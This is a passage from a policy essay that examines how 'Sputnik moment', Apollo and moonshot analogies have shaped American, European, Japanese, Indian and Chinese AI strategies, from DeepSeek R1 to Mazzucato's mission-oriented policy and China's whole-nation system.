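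Schmidt's demands were fairly modest. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists. American universities had wanted such things for years, and Schmidt now gave competition with China as the reason. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported that Donald Trump's budget request for 2018 would cut $4.3 billion from basic science and research, about 13 percent compared with 2016. Trump's travel ban also kept out Iranian computer scientists, whom Schmidt said he wanted in the country and working for Alphabet and Google. He disliked the term "arms race" and thought the United States should become "more like us" rather than copy Chinese policy.

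Schmidt also said he didn't care whether the country got there through fear or through leadership. His example was the interstate highway system, which had benefited Americans whether or not the military needed it to move missiles. The example is flawed because President Eisenhower signed the main highway law in 1956, a year before Sputnik. But it illustrates an assumption behind many declarations of a Sputnik moment, that a false alarm does no great harm if the government spends the money on something useful.

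Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defence until that summer, heard the speech and agreed that the country needed a strategy. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* reports his proposal for an AI reserve corps. The government would pay for promising students' education, and in return they would serve part-time while working for Alphabet, Facebook or any other employer. Reporters asked whether Americans would make a large effort without an event that frightened voters as much as Sputnik had. Work replied, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind."

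According to the headline above that reply, the Sputnik moment had arrived, but Work assumed it hadn't and was asking for the response in advance. Allen ended his commentary in almost the same way, warning that a country that waited for its wake-up call would probably be too late. This is a reasonable concern, because if a lead in AI lets a country improve its AI faster, a rival's public triumph may come when it is too late to respond. But Americans did wait for Sputnik, and they still caught up. Such a warning is also very hard to check, since the absence of any Chinese triumph counts as a reason to hurry.

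Schmidt had used the fear of China to ask for public money and open borders, and the fear outlasted those requests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American anxiety about losing to China in AI from the 2017 plan and describes how companies used that anxiety. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used it to ask for lighter regulation, telling senators that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used it to sell AI to the military, and the Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Schmidt went on to chair a national commission on AI.

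### DeepSeek R1 and the market fall

The visible feat missing in 2017 seemed to come on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a small fraction of the price, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and its free app went to the top of the download charts.

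On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). Andreessen made the phrase famous, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had applied it to DeepSeek more than two weeks before the market reacted, according to *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025). R1 was not yet out when Lehane spoke to Albergotti, so he must have been thinking of DeepSeek's earlier models. Brunswick Review (2025) also credits Lehane with warning that an AI Sputnik moment was coming.

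On Monday 27 January investors wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American technology companies. Nvidia, the chipmaker, lost $589 billion, one of the biggest falls in history according to Mok. Albergotti blames the panic partly on what Andreessen and others said. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts points instead to DeepSeek's low training costs. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model it released before R1, for a reported $5.6 million, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If good models needed so much less computing power, Nvidia might sell fewer chips, and American AI companies would face tougher competition than investors had assumed. The $5.6 million excluded hardware, labour and experiments, so the true difference was smaller.

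Congress reacted to Sputnik by spending more on space, whereas investors reacted to DeepSeek by doubting whether so much spending on AI was necessary. Lehane wanted them to conclude that more was needed. By Albergotti's account, he had used the phrase "Sputnik moment" to argue that the United States should do all it could to attract hundreds of billions of dollars in global investment. After the market fell, Lehane wrote in *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition* that failing to build AI infrastructure faster would hand the future to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI stood to receive much of that infrastructure.

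Treating a cheap model as proof that a country must spend more seems odd at first. The usual answer is Jevons' paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* uses it to predict that demand for powerful chips will grow. The prediction is plausible, and the big American technology companies did keep increasing their capital spending. But the argument is about prices and demand, and it does not depend on DeepSeek being Chinese.

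### What policy people attached to DeepSeek

Policymakers and business commentators widely described R1 as a Sputnik moment, according to American Affairs. Much of what they might have demanded was already happening. President Trump had announced Stargate, a private venture to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure, on the second day of his new term, almost a week before the market fell (GBH, 2025). That same week, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and offering a five-point plan, according to Transformer. Unlike NASA, which was created after Sputnik, Stargate was announced before the DeepSeek panic and could not have been a response to it.

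On 30 January, three days after the stock market fall, OpenAI announced a partnership to supply the US national laboratories with models for cybersecurity, energy infrastructure and nuclear security. The agreement would have taken longer than three days to negotiate, so DeepSeek probably influenced when OpenAI announced it, not the decision to make it.

Commentators used the phrase "Sputnik moment" to argue for policies that were hard to combine. In The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*, the economist Sebastien Laye first concedes that the United States was not fundamentally behind, as it had been in 1957. He nevertheless ends by asking the country to embrace "this new Sputnik moment" with an "Apollo Program for AI", new energy supplies, protected laboratories run jointly by the state and companies, and stricter export controls on chips. In the CSIS commentary, the data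 fellow Yasir Atalan says that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", and he also calls for more infrastructure. But he thinks blanket export controls push other countries to innovate around them, and he wants narrower controls with better enforcement. He also proposes tax credits for open-source AI, which are hard to reconcile with Laye's wish to keep American research hidden from foreigners.

Both men deny that R1 was a Sputnik moment but still want the country to mobilise, to prevent a real one. Work had reasoned in the same way in 2017. Since the conclusion is the same whether or not a Sputnik moment has happened, the event adds little support to it.

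### Was R1 like Sputnik?

R1 was impressive, but it gave China nothing that American companies lacked. Kenan Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, says it was not a technical advance on existing models and was neither faster nor cleverer than ChatGPT or Claude. He cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which DeepSeek's chatbot gave false answers to 30 percent of questions and no answer to 53 percent, compared with 40 and 22 percent for ten leading chatbots. Andrew Mayne, formerly of OpenAI, preferred to call it "a Buran moment", after the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle, according to Reason (2025). The United States had no satellite in orbit when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, but by the time R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI already had o1 and had announced its successor, o3.

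DeepSeek also published its methods and model weights, so any American company with more computing power could use them. Sputnik came out of a secret programme that owed little to American expertise, as the CSIS commentary points out, while DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips and drew on American research. DeepSeek also surprised fewer people than it seemed to. AI researchers had noticed the company nearly a year and a half earlier, according to The Insider, and Albergotti writes that nobody in the industry had doubted that China was close.

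A third difference is that a private company made R1, not a government. Malik suspects that a similar model from an American university would have won praise without global upheaval, and that people were afraid of R1's Chinese origin. Atalan is less sure that the state had no part. Three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at about the same time, and he thinks the government probably coordinated the announcements. His evidence is the timing, but the approaching Lunar New Year holiday, which he also mentions, could explain it equally well.

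People who defended the comparison had two decent replies. Alex Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, writing from Andreessen's own firm, recalled that the original satellite "didn't do much" except beep, but it mattered because it woke Americans up. On this view, R1 did not have to be technically remarkable for the comparison to hold. The second reply was that R1's low cost was itself an achievement. Aravind Srinivas, founder of the AI company Perplexity, praised DeepSeek for halving its computing needs by storing numbers in a more compact format without losing accuracy, and told CNBC that China was no longer merely a copycat, as Hetzner reports. RUSI counters that Western companies already knew many of these techniques and had experimented with them, though they had not shown the public a leading model at that price.

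If a Sputnik moment is whatever wakes people up, as Rampell's reply implies, then R1 qualifies, but the term no longer indicates who is ahead, which is how many people understood it. On the day of the market fall, Gary Marcus (2025) wrote in *China just redefined the global AI race* that the race for AI supremacy was over for the time being and that the United States had not won it. The gap in computing power suggested otherwise. Mint's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. It also observes that the Soviet Union produced Sputnik and still missed the computer revolution.

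Roberts defines a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which China surpasses American capabilities. This could happen suddenly, through an advance in a different kind of AI, such as the brain-inspired systems that Chinese scientists are exploring with state support. It could also happen gradually, if Chinese companies used cheap models across the economy so much better than American companies did that a productivity gap opened over years. The gradual path may be the more serious one, and the Sputnik comparison prepares people badly for it because it leads them to expect a sudden event.

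### The phrase in 2026

By mid-2025 some writers were waiting for something bigger than DeepSeek. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next 'Sputnik Moment'?* described an advance that would both show a clear strategic advantage and capture the public imagination. In 2026 writers have applied the phrase to trends rather than single events. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus*, uses it for patents from Chinese universities. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, studied Chinese patents in technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical. They found that universities had contributed far more than state-owned enterprises, that fewer than one patent in ten involved an inventor with American experience or training, and that quality had not declined relative to American patents as the numbers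 rose. These findings are better evidence of a strong rival than a week of app downloads, but a rising patent count is unlikely to cause the kind of public shock that gave Sputnik its political force.

Chinese official media now reject the comparison. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) complains that Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality" treat DeepSeek as a new Sputnik to justify confrontation between blocs. It prefers "DeepSeek moment", as a name for cheap and open Chinese technology that benefits everyone. The Chinese professors and Kai-Fu Lee had been comfortable with the Sputnik comparison when China was catching up, and the objection appeared once China was causing the alarm. People's Daily, as the Communist Party's newspaper, has an obvious interest in making that alarm seem foolish, but it is right that people who invoke Sputnik generally want a contest.

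A *Foreign Policy* essay, which Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarises in Russian, draws a different lesson from the same years. After 1957 the US Air Force wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The essay suggests that Washington may be making a worse mistake by judging the AI contest on the performance of the best models, while Beijing judges it on how widely people use AI. On performance, at least, Schmidt's date has passed without the result he feared. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models are a few months behind.

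The phrase "Sputnik moment" probably has less influence on policy in 2026 than it had even in early 2025, and it may not have had much then. It is naturally used to call for money and urgency, but American companies are already spending far more on AI than Schmidt asked the government for. The belief that the United States is in a race with China is still very influential, and lawmakers who hold it have little reason to wait for a Sputnik moment or to ask whether one has happened. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that people can get almost anything done by attaching the word China to it.

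## Apollo, moonshots and missions in national AI strategies

A year before Eric Schmidt used Sputnik to ask for more public research money, Barack Obama made a similar point with Apollo, without mentioning a foreign rival in his comparison. He was guest-editing the November 2016 issue of WIRED and chose Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him at the White House. WIRED published the interview online on 12 October, according to MIT News.

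### Obama's $80 billion

Obama said somebody had reminded him that the space programme took half a percent of GDP. He said that would mean $80 billion a year for AI in today's dollars, and "right now we're spending probably less than a billion", as quoted in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*.

Both figures were rough. Half a percent of American GDP in 2016 was over $90 billion, so $80 billion is closer to the 0.4% that the Congressional Research Service gives for Apollo's peak year. The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, released with the interview, put unclassified federal research and development on AI slightly higher than he did, at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and $1.2 billion in 2016. Apollo's peak share of GDP would still have been more than sixty times as much.

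Obama wanted the government to have "a relatively light touch", invest heavily in research, and become more involved in regulation as the technology matured. He did not ask Congress for $80 billion, and he named no goal, deadline or agency to run the work. He argued for public funding on the grounds that people who wanted the values of a diverse community built into AI would have to help pay for it. Ito had observed that most of the billion-dollar laboratories were now at companies, and Obama complained that the country's commitment to basic research had weakened. His comparison was therefore about the public's share of AI research, and it doesn't fit any of the four meanings of the Manhattan Project slogan very well.

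The official request was much smaller than the comparison suggested. The White House report expected the private sector to be the main engine of progress and recommended a "steady increase" in research spending, especially on basic and long-term work. Its reasoning was economic. Companies do too little basic research because they pay the whole cost but capture only part of the benefit. The report cites studies estimating that total research spending is between a quarter and a half of the optimal level, which is a good argument for doubling or quadrupling a budget but not for multiplying it by sixty.

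Federal spending on AI research remained far below Obama's $80 billion during Donald Trump's first administration. A White House fact sheet said that unclassified spending had grown by more than 40% since 2015, which would make it about $1.5 billion. MeriTalk reported that the 2020 budget requested $973.5 million for civilian AI research, and the White House then promised to double non-defence spending by 2022. These totals cover different things and can't be treated as one series, but even the doubled figure would have been only about a fortieth of $80 billion. Companies now spend many times $80 billion, so anyone who repeats Obama's comparison today has to make it about who pays, which was his real subject.

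### How a mission works

Obama invoked only Apollo's budget. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has tried to turn the rest of Apollo into a method called mission-oriented innovation policy. Under this method, a government sets a concrete public goal with a deadline and directs research, procurement and industry toward it. Carlos Moedas, then the European commissioner for research, asked her how the European Union could do this, and she answered in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (Mazzucato, 2018).

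In Mazzucato's scheme, a mission is smaller than a challenge and larger than a project. Conserving the oceans is a challenge, too broad for anyone to act on directly. A plastic-free ocean could be a mission. It would include many projects to develop new materials and ways of collecting waste, and to study how microplastics affect health and why people don't recycle. The government chooses the problem and leaves the solutions open. Mazzucato insists that no single technology or approach should be able to achieve a mission, partly because some of the attempts will fail.

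Under Mariana Mazzucato's criteria, a mission needs a target that people can check. The target can be binary, like landing a man on the Moon and returning him, or numerical, like cutting manufacturing's carbon emissions by a given percentage from a stated baseline. The deadline should be far enough away for researchers and companies to build working relationships. The mission should be risky but feasible, at least in theory, within that time, and it should prompt research and investment that companies would not otherwise undertake. It should involve several industries and disciplines, including the social sciences, and matter to a large part of the population. Her follow-up report, *Governing missions*, kept these criteria.

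Mazzucato wants politicians to guide the choice of missions and the public to take an active part. Her model is the Energiewende, Germany's turn away from nuclear power and fossil fuels. It grew out of decades of green campaigning and became a mission after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, much as Apollo followed Soviet successes in space. Germany set a clear target of leaving nuclear power by 2022 and closed its last reactors in April 2023, only a few months late. But closing reactors required a political decision and other sources of electricity rather than an invention, so the example is better evidence that missions can meet targets than that they produce innovation. By 2019 she was arguing that citizens should help formulate missions so that officials did not impose them, as Science|Business' *Mariana Mazzucato* (2019) reported.

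Mission managers publish progress against intermediate milestones and release each round of money only when the previous milestone has been met. They can add funds if a little more would be enough to reach the goal, move money away from projects that aren't contributing, or end the mission if the goal is out of reach. Governments are usually less strict with the ambitions they announce.

Mazzucato allows that a mission that misses its objective may still count as at least a partial success if it produced wide benefits along the way. She says that many of Apollo's spin-offs, such as the integrated circuit, would have come even if Armstrong had never set foot on the Moon. Research does pay off in unplanned ways, but engineers invented the integrated circuit in the late 1950s, before Kennedy proposed the landing. Apollo helped the industry by buying a great many of the circuits early on, which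 is a smaller contribution than producing the invention. A government that can point to spin-offs of this kind after the fact will rarely have to admit that a mission failed.

AI has a modest place in the scheme, as one of several fields that might contribute to a health mission and as a tool for tracking progress. The closest parallel is her remark that a mission on quantum computing would need to be framed around what the technology could do, for example in cyber security or health care. By that standard, finding more cancers early could be a mission, with AI among the methods, but "leading the world in AI" is not one because it names a technology and a rank.

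### Nelson's objection

On the eve of the first Moon landing, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy marched to the launch site with up to 150 people, many from poor black families, and told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Paine answered that poverty was such a great problem that "it makes the Apollo program look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic*. He added that NASA would not launch if that would solve those problems.

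The economist Richard Nelson took up the same contrast in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, asking why a country could land a man on the Moon but do so little about slums, poverty and illiteracy. In Mazzucato's summary, he partly blamed politics but thought the main trouble was that science and technology alone could not solve such problems. Nelson (2011) found the same unevenness in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*: medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that once killed people, while the way societies educate children had hardly improved.

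The most useful account of why some fields advance faster than others is Nelson's *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002). Nelson observed that the fast-moving fields all seem to have a strong applied science or engineering discipline behind them. Such a discipline helps inventors judge which paths are likely to lead somewhere, and lets them test an idea cheaply in a wind tunnel, a pilot plant or a computer model before anyone has to rely on it. A new way of running a school can't be tested like this. People have to try it on real children over years, and then work out whether the method, the teacher or the neighbourhood made the difference. Nelson also separates physical technologies, the recipes and machines, from social technologies, the ways in which people divide up work and coordinate it. Heart operations and schools need both kinds, but a crash programme is much better at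 supplying the physical ones.

AI falls on the Moon's side of this division because researchers can change a model, run it on thousands of test questions and have the result within hours. Nelson allows that a technology can keep advancing even where the underlying science is weak, if people can produce variations, judge them in use and copy the good ones. This fits AI's progress without a theory of intelligence. But many of the uses governments say they want AI for are in schools, hospitals and public offices, where testing is slow and results are hard to copy. A government could therefore get the more powerful AI it paid for and see little change in the services that justified the spending.

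Another difficulty is that many different people have to adopt the result, whereas the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket. Mowery, Nelson and Martin made this argument against an Apollo programme for the climate in *Technology policy and global warming*. Clean energy has to win over power companies, farmers and drivers all over the world, often by replacing something that already works and costs less. It also threatens established industries, which oppose it politically. AI for public services fully shares the adoption problem and faces much of the same political opposition.

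Mazzucato accepts most of this. She writes that social challenges are more complex than going to the Moon, and that solving them takes sociology, politics and economics as well as technology, together with a deliberate decision to direct innovation at them. A well-designed mission, she says, can bring these together. This is a fair account of what a mission should contain, but it doesn't show that a mission can do what Nelson found so rare. Apollo, whose success gives missions their appeal, didn't have to do it, so the evidence would have to come from missions that have changed schools or hospitals. Her German example is about power stations.

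A DARPA project offers some evidence against the gloomiest reading of Nelson. The agency paid for a digital tutor, a program that imitates the exchange between an expert and a beginner, to train new Navy recruits as IT administrators. According to the White House report, an evaluation found that these recruits frequently outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years' experience, both in written tests and in solving real problems. So a machine can improve teaching, sometimes by a lot. But fixing computer systems is an unusually testable skill, and the same report says that digital tutors were expensive to develop and that nobody had a repeatable method for making good ones. Nelson thought education lacked just such a method. Language models may have made tutors much cheaper to build, but it is still unclear whether schools can tell a good tutor from a bad one.

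### Missions and moonshots in practice

Governments quickly adopted the vocabulary. Britain's 2017 industrial strategy named four grand challenges, one of which was AI and the data economy, and Mazzucato notes that a new commission at her university was given the task of turning them into missions. The AI challenge initially aimed to put Britain at the forefront of the AI and data revolution, which is again a goal about rank. In May 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, set a more specific goal. Britain would use data, AI and innovation to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030, and within fifteen years 50,000 more people a year would have their cancer diagnosed at an early stage. The cancer figure is a proper mission target, though "transform" is impossible to check. Funding came through several packages, the best known of which was an AI "sector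 deal" in April 2018. It was worth almost £1 billion from government, industry and universities, only some of it for health.

The mission lapsed in March 2021, nine years before its 2030 deadline, when Boris Johnson's government replaced the industrial strategy and its grand challenges with a new plan for growth. By then the National Health Service had adopted its own target of diagnosing three-quarters of cancers early by 2028, which does not depend on AI, so the medical goal outlived the AI programme that had announced it. Supporters of missions can take some comfort from this, since the problem is supposed to matter more than the technology. But the programme did not provide the long-term direction it had promised. It ended after a change of prime minister within the same party, whereas Kennedy's goal survived his death and two changes of president.

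Japan alluded to Apollo in the name of its Moonshot Research and Development Program, which started with about ¥100 billion, then roughly $900 million. In January 2020 the government adopted the program's first set of goals. One was to create, by 2050, AI robots that learn on their own, adapt to their surroundings, become more intelligent and act alongside people. An interim target for 2030 calls for robots with which at least 90% of people feel comfortable. Kennedy gave Apollo less than nine years. Japan may have allowed thirty because its ten-year Fifth Generation project had failed. But a deadline that distant puts little pressure on the officials who chose it, since few of them will be in office when the goal can be judged met or missed. The 2030 target is near enough to be useful, but it measures how people feel about a robot, which may have little to do with how capable the robot is.

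In India, "mission" is an ordinary administrative word for a large centrally funded scheme, and the IndiaAI Mission owes its name more to that usage than to Apollo. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore (some $1.25 billion) over five years. Its clearest target was to give start-ups and researchers access to at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run. By the end of 2025 the government reported about 38,000, so India far exceeded its target years early, which neither Britain nor Japan can claim. But the target covers only equipment, which officials can buy with reasonable certainty. It is harder to ensure that Indian companies and hospitals do anything valuable with the chips, and the scheme has no comparable figure for that.

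The European Union had a moonshot for machine intelligence before Mazzucato wrote her report, though it did not use the word. The Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, was one of the Union's "flagships", research programmes meant to attract about €1 billion each from various sources. Its founder hoped to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter that the approach was premature, and the managers changed course. The project ended in 2023 with brain atlases and computing tools but no simulated brain. Mazzucato complained that the flagships had not put enough emphasis on public engagement or on goals that mattered to society. The Human Brain Project's original goal was clear and inspiring, but it was not feasible in ten years, which was a worse problem and one that her criteria also cover.

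The Union did adopt five missions in her sense, on cancer, adaptation to climate change, oceans, cities and soil, but none on AI. Science|Business had reported that each was due to receive between €5 billion and €10 billion, but VoxEU's *Low funding jeopardises European Commission's innovation missions* warned that the money would fall short. Europeans who want a large common effort on AI more often ask for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

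Britain's cancer target and India's chip target are the only ones that anyone could check, and neither specifies a level of machine intelligence. Japan and the Human Brain Project did aim for intelligence itself, but Japan set a deadline too distant for today's voters to hold the government to it, and the Human Brain Project missed its deadline.

### Apollo as an alternative to the Manhattan Project

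American advocates of Apollo were arguing against a more specific proposal, a congressional commission on China's November 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project-like programme to build AGI. In April 2025, Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted that the country needed a very large AGI effort but objected to using the Manhattan Project as the model. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, works on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND, a research organisation. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

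They start from the size of the two programmes, which they put at about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today. That was the peak share, so a copy of either would cost well under $100 billion in most years. Their main argument is that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, whereas the Manhattan Project produced a single weapon and Apollo produced guidance and propulsion techniques with both civilian and military uses. The winner, they argue, will therefore be the country that applies AGI best across the whole economy, and a country that treats it as a "wonder weapon" will prepare for the wrong contest.

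| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Chessen and Martell's AGI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working bomb | A man on the Moon and safely back within the decade | Seven aims, with no finishing line |
| Who pays | The Treasury | The Treasury | The federal government, alongside states and companies |
| Who controls it | The Army | NASA, a civilian agency | Civilians, with no agency named |
| Secrecy | Very strict, though Soviet agents got in | A public programme | Public, with the models guarded against theft |
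| Rival | Germany, which never began full production | The Soviet Union, in the same race | China, in a race they want to keep peaceful |

Chessen and Martell's strongest argument is against secrecy. They believe that people adopt technologies they trust, and that a secret military programme would be the surest way to make Americans suspicious of AI. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States in seventy years, yet lost public support because people associated it with weapons and invisible radiation. This explanation leaves out the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the cost of reactors, but their argument holds even if the association with weapons was only part of the cause. If the aim is for teachers, doctors and small businesses to use AI, it makes little sense to begin by hiding the work from them. Secrecy would also be hard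 to maintain, because knowledge of how to build AI models has been spreading around the world since 2017.

They are less convincing about the race. A Manhattan Project, they say, would draw the United States into a contest to build power stations and data centres that it might not win, since China plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. Yet their own programme would rapidly expand American energy production so that the country can lead the world in AGI. They also hope the Apollo name will make AGI look like a peaceful scientific endeavour, but that depends on people forgetting that Apollo, though peaceful compared with a bomb, was a race from the start.

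Their seven aims are to spread AI through society, develop civilian uses, fund alternatives to the dominant kind of model, fund safety and security research, build a national store of data, expand energy supply, and conduct diplomacy with China. Several are sensible, and publicly funding alternative models is a particularly good idea because companies have the least reason to do it. But Apollo is a bad precedent for the first aim, which matters most to their argument, because NASA built rockets for its own use.

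Chessen and Martell themselves point to a better precedent when they propose an AI version of the agricultural extension offices that advise American farmers. Mowery and colleagues cite agricultural research as one of the government programmes that worked. It took 39% of federal research and development spending in 1940. Washington and the states shared the cost, and local research stations helped choose what to study because soils, crops and climates differed. Many studies found high returns on the spending, and by the 1970s industry was funding at least half of the research. Unlike Apollo, this was a whole-of-society programme, but it had no launch day, and promising an extension office for AI would win a president little public enthusiasm.

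Education is the strongest evidence that Apollo reached the whole of society. Chessen and Martell mention that Martell's mother took a mathematics degree in 1962 on a scholarship connected with the programme, one of thousands of people whom such schemes brought into science and engineering. An AI programme could provide the same benefit, but it could do so by paying for scholarships, without a project like Apollo.

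### Is there a Moon?

AGI could serve as a Moon landing only if people agreed in advance on a result they could recognise. White House staff looked for such a result in 2016 by asking researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and they received three kinds of answer. Some expected single systems to handle a steadily wider range of loosely defined tasks, and their suggested milestone was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for one method that could do work that had previously needed several. The rest named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned in one task to another. Their example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

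Ordinary chatbots now do both of those things, and one broad family of models writes, translates, programs and describes pictures. Much of what the last two groups were waiting for has therefore happened, but it did not settle whether AGI had arrived. The cleaning robot is easier to judge, but the usual definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to clean. The milestones were useful as signs of progress, which is all the White House wanted from them, but they would have been poor tests of whether AGI had been achieved.

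Defining the goal as AI that matches people across "nearly all" cognitive tasks is part of the trouble, because somebody has to list the tasks, choose the people and decide how many exceptions to allow. Chessen and Martell write of a "jagged frontier", meaning that a system can be brilliant at one task and poor at another that looks easier, so two reasonable lists could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A government could fix a test beforehand and have outsiders run it, which would give it a binary target like Apollo's. But the Moon landing was itself Apollo's goal, while a test would cover only some of the abilities the government cares about. Developers would work toward the test, and a pass would prove less about everything it left out.

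Chessen and Martell say the programme should pursue concrete, measurably effective uses instead of AGI "solely as an abstract achievement", so AGI is not really their equivalent of the Moon landing. They suggest personalised education, health care delivery, more responsive government and cyber defence, but attach no numbers or dates to any of these. Education is the field Nelson repeatedly cited as the one where know-how had barely advanced.

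If the programme instead promised that every ten-year-old in the country would read at a set level by 2035, it would be a mission by Mazzucato's criteria, with a public result that parents could check. It would also have to stay open to methods other than AI, such as more teachers or smaller classes, and the children might reach the target with existing models. Spending $100 billion a year on AGI would then need a separate justification.

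## China's new whole-nation system and its use for AI

Chinese leaders can invoke a great technological effort of their own, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which gave the country nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and its first satellite. They present their current technology policy, the new whole-nation system (*xinxing juguo tizhi*), as an updated version of the way that programme was organised. Under this system, the state concentrates its own resources and those of companies and universities on chosen technologies, while still using markets. Some Americans have concluded that China already has a Manhattan Project for AI. The case for this is fair in chipmaking equipment but weak in AI models.

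### Two Bombs, One Satellite

Writers disagree on what the two bombs were. Gao (2024) counts the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile in *China's 'Two Bombs and One Satellite' legacy fuels nuclear, space advancement*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) count the atomic and hydrogen bombs in *Reorganization of China’s Science and Technology System*, and mention the missile only as the satellite's launcher. They say China successfully tested all of these between 1964 and 1970.

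Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* recounts that the Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers from China in 1960. Two years later, the Communist Party created a Central Special Commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai. Zhou reported to Mao Zedong and the party's top committee, and because he also ran the government, he could make rival ministries work together. The commission coordinated 26 ministries and 900 organisations.

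Chinese accounts of the programme tend to be admiring. Jiang Xiaosheng (2025), who works at a nuclear industry plant, writes in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* that industrial ministries, the academy, universities, defence institutes and local bodies formed five scientific armies and fought a war of annihilation. Jiang replaces the satellite with a nuclear submarine. He believes the method still has lessons for weapons development and for fields well beyond it.

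In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025), Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist in Chinese defence technology at the University of California, San Diego, agrees that the weapons scientists did original research, since nobody would sell them the technology. But he thinks little of that originality reached the factories, which produced few weapons. Groves, by contrast, spent most of the Manhattan Project's money on production. China was also so poor that its leaders could fund only a handful of projects, which made setting priorities easier than it is now.

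The programme lost its privileged place in the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping turned the country toward economic growth. Later leaders set up the same kind of commission when they felt threatened, one in 1989, after Western governments cut off military technology over the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and another in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. So China has its own habit, not learned from Sputnik, of responding to shocks with technological mobilisation.

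By Gao's dates, the leadership also began promoting the "spirit" of Two Bombs, One Satellite in 1999. Gao lists its virtues as patriotism, dedication, hard work and the courage to scale new heights in science. Americans had started calling for new Manhattan Projects in the same decade. In both countries the slogan spread long after the bomb was built, although in China the government spread it.

### How the system became "new"

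"Whole-nation system" is an older and looser term, which Chinese speakers also use for how the country selects and trains Olympic athletes. It implies that individuals serve the nation, with little detail about how. In the weapons programmes, it meant the state could take the best people and equipment from anywhere and spend almost without limit on a few military goals.

In *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, dates the new version to around 2019 and credits President Xi Jinping's leadership with first formally setting it out. The phrase is older than Xi's presidency. In 2006 the government started 16 "megaprojects" in science and technology, which it wanted to run in an economy that by then contained many private firms. According to Naughton and colleagues, the science ministry's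 megaproject office held a seminar on the "new" whole-nation system in Shanghai in 2011, and a joint party and government document used the term the following year. Xi used it in 2015 when he explained the party's proposals for the next five-year plan.

The new whole-nation system became official policy in October 2019, when the party's Central Committee called for such a system to develop "key core technologies" in a socialist market economy. By then the United States was restricting sales to Chinese technology companies. In 2018, a newspaper close to the science ministry had published a list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners controlled, including advanced chips and the machines that print them. The pandemic delayed the work but added to the anxiety behind it. In April 2020 Xi described the pandemic as a "stress test" of China's industrial economy, according to the Jamestown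 Foundation's *A Five Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*.

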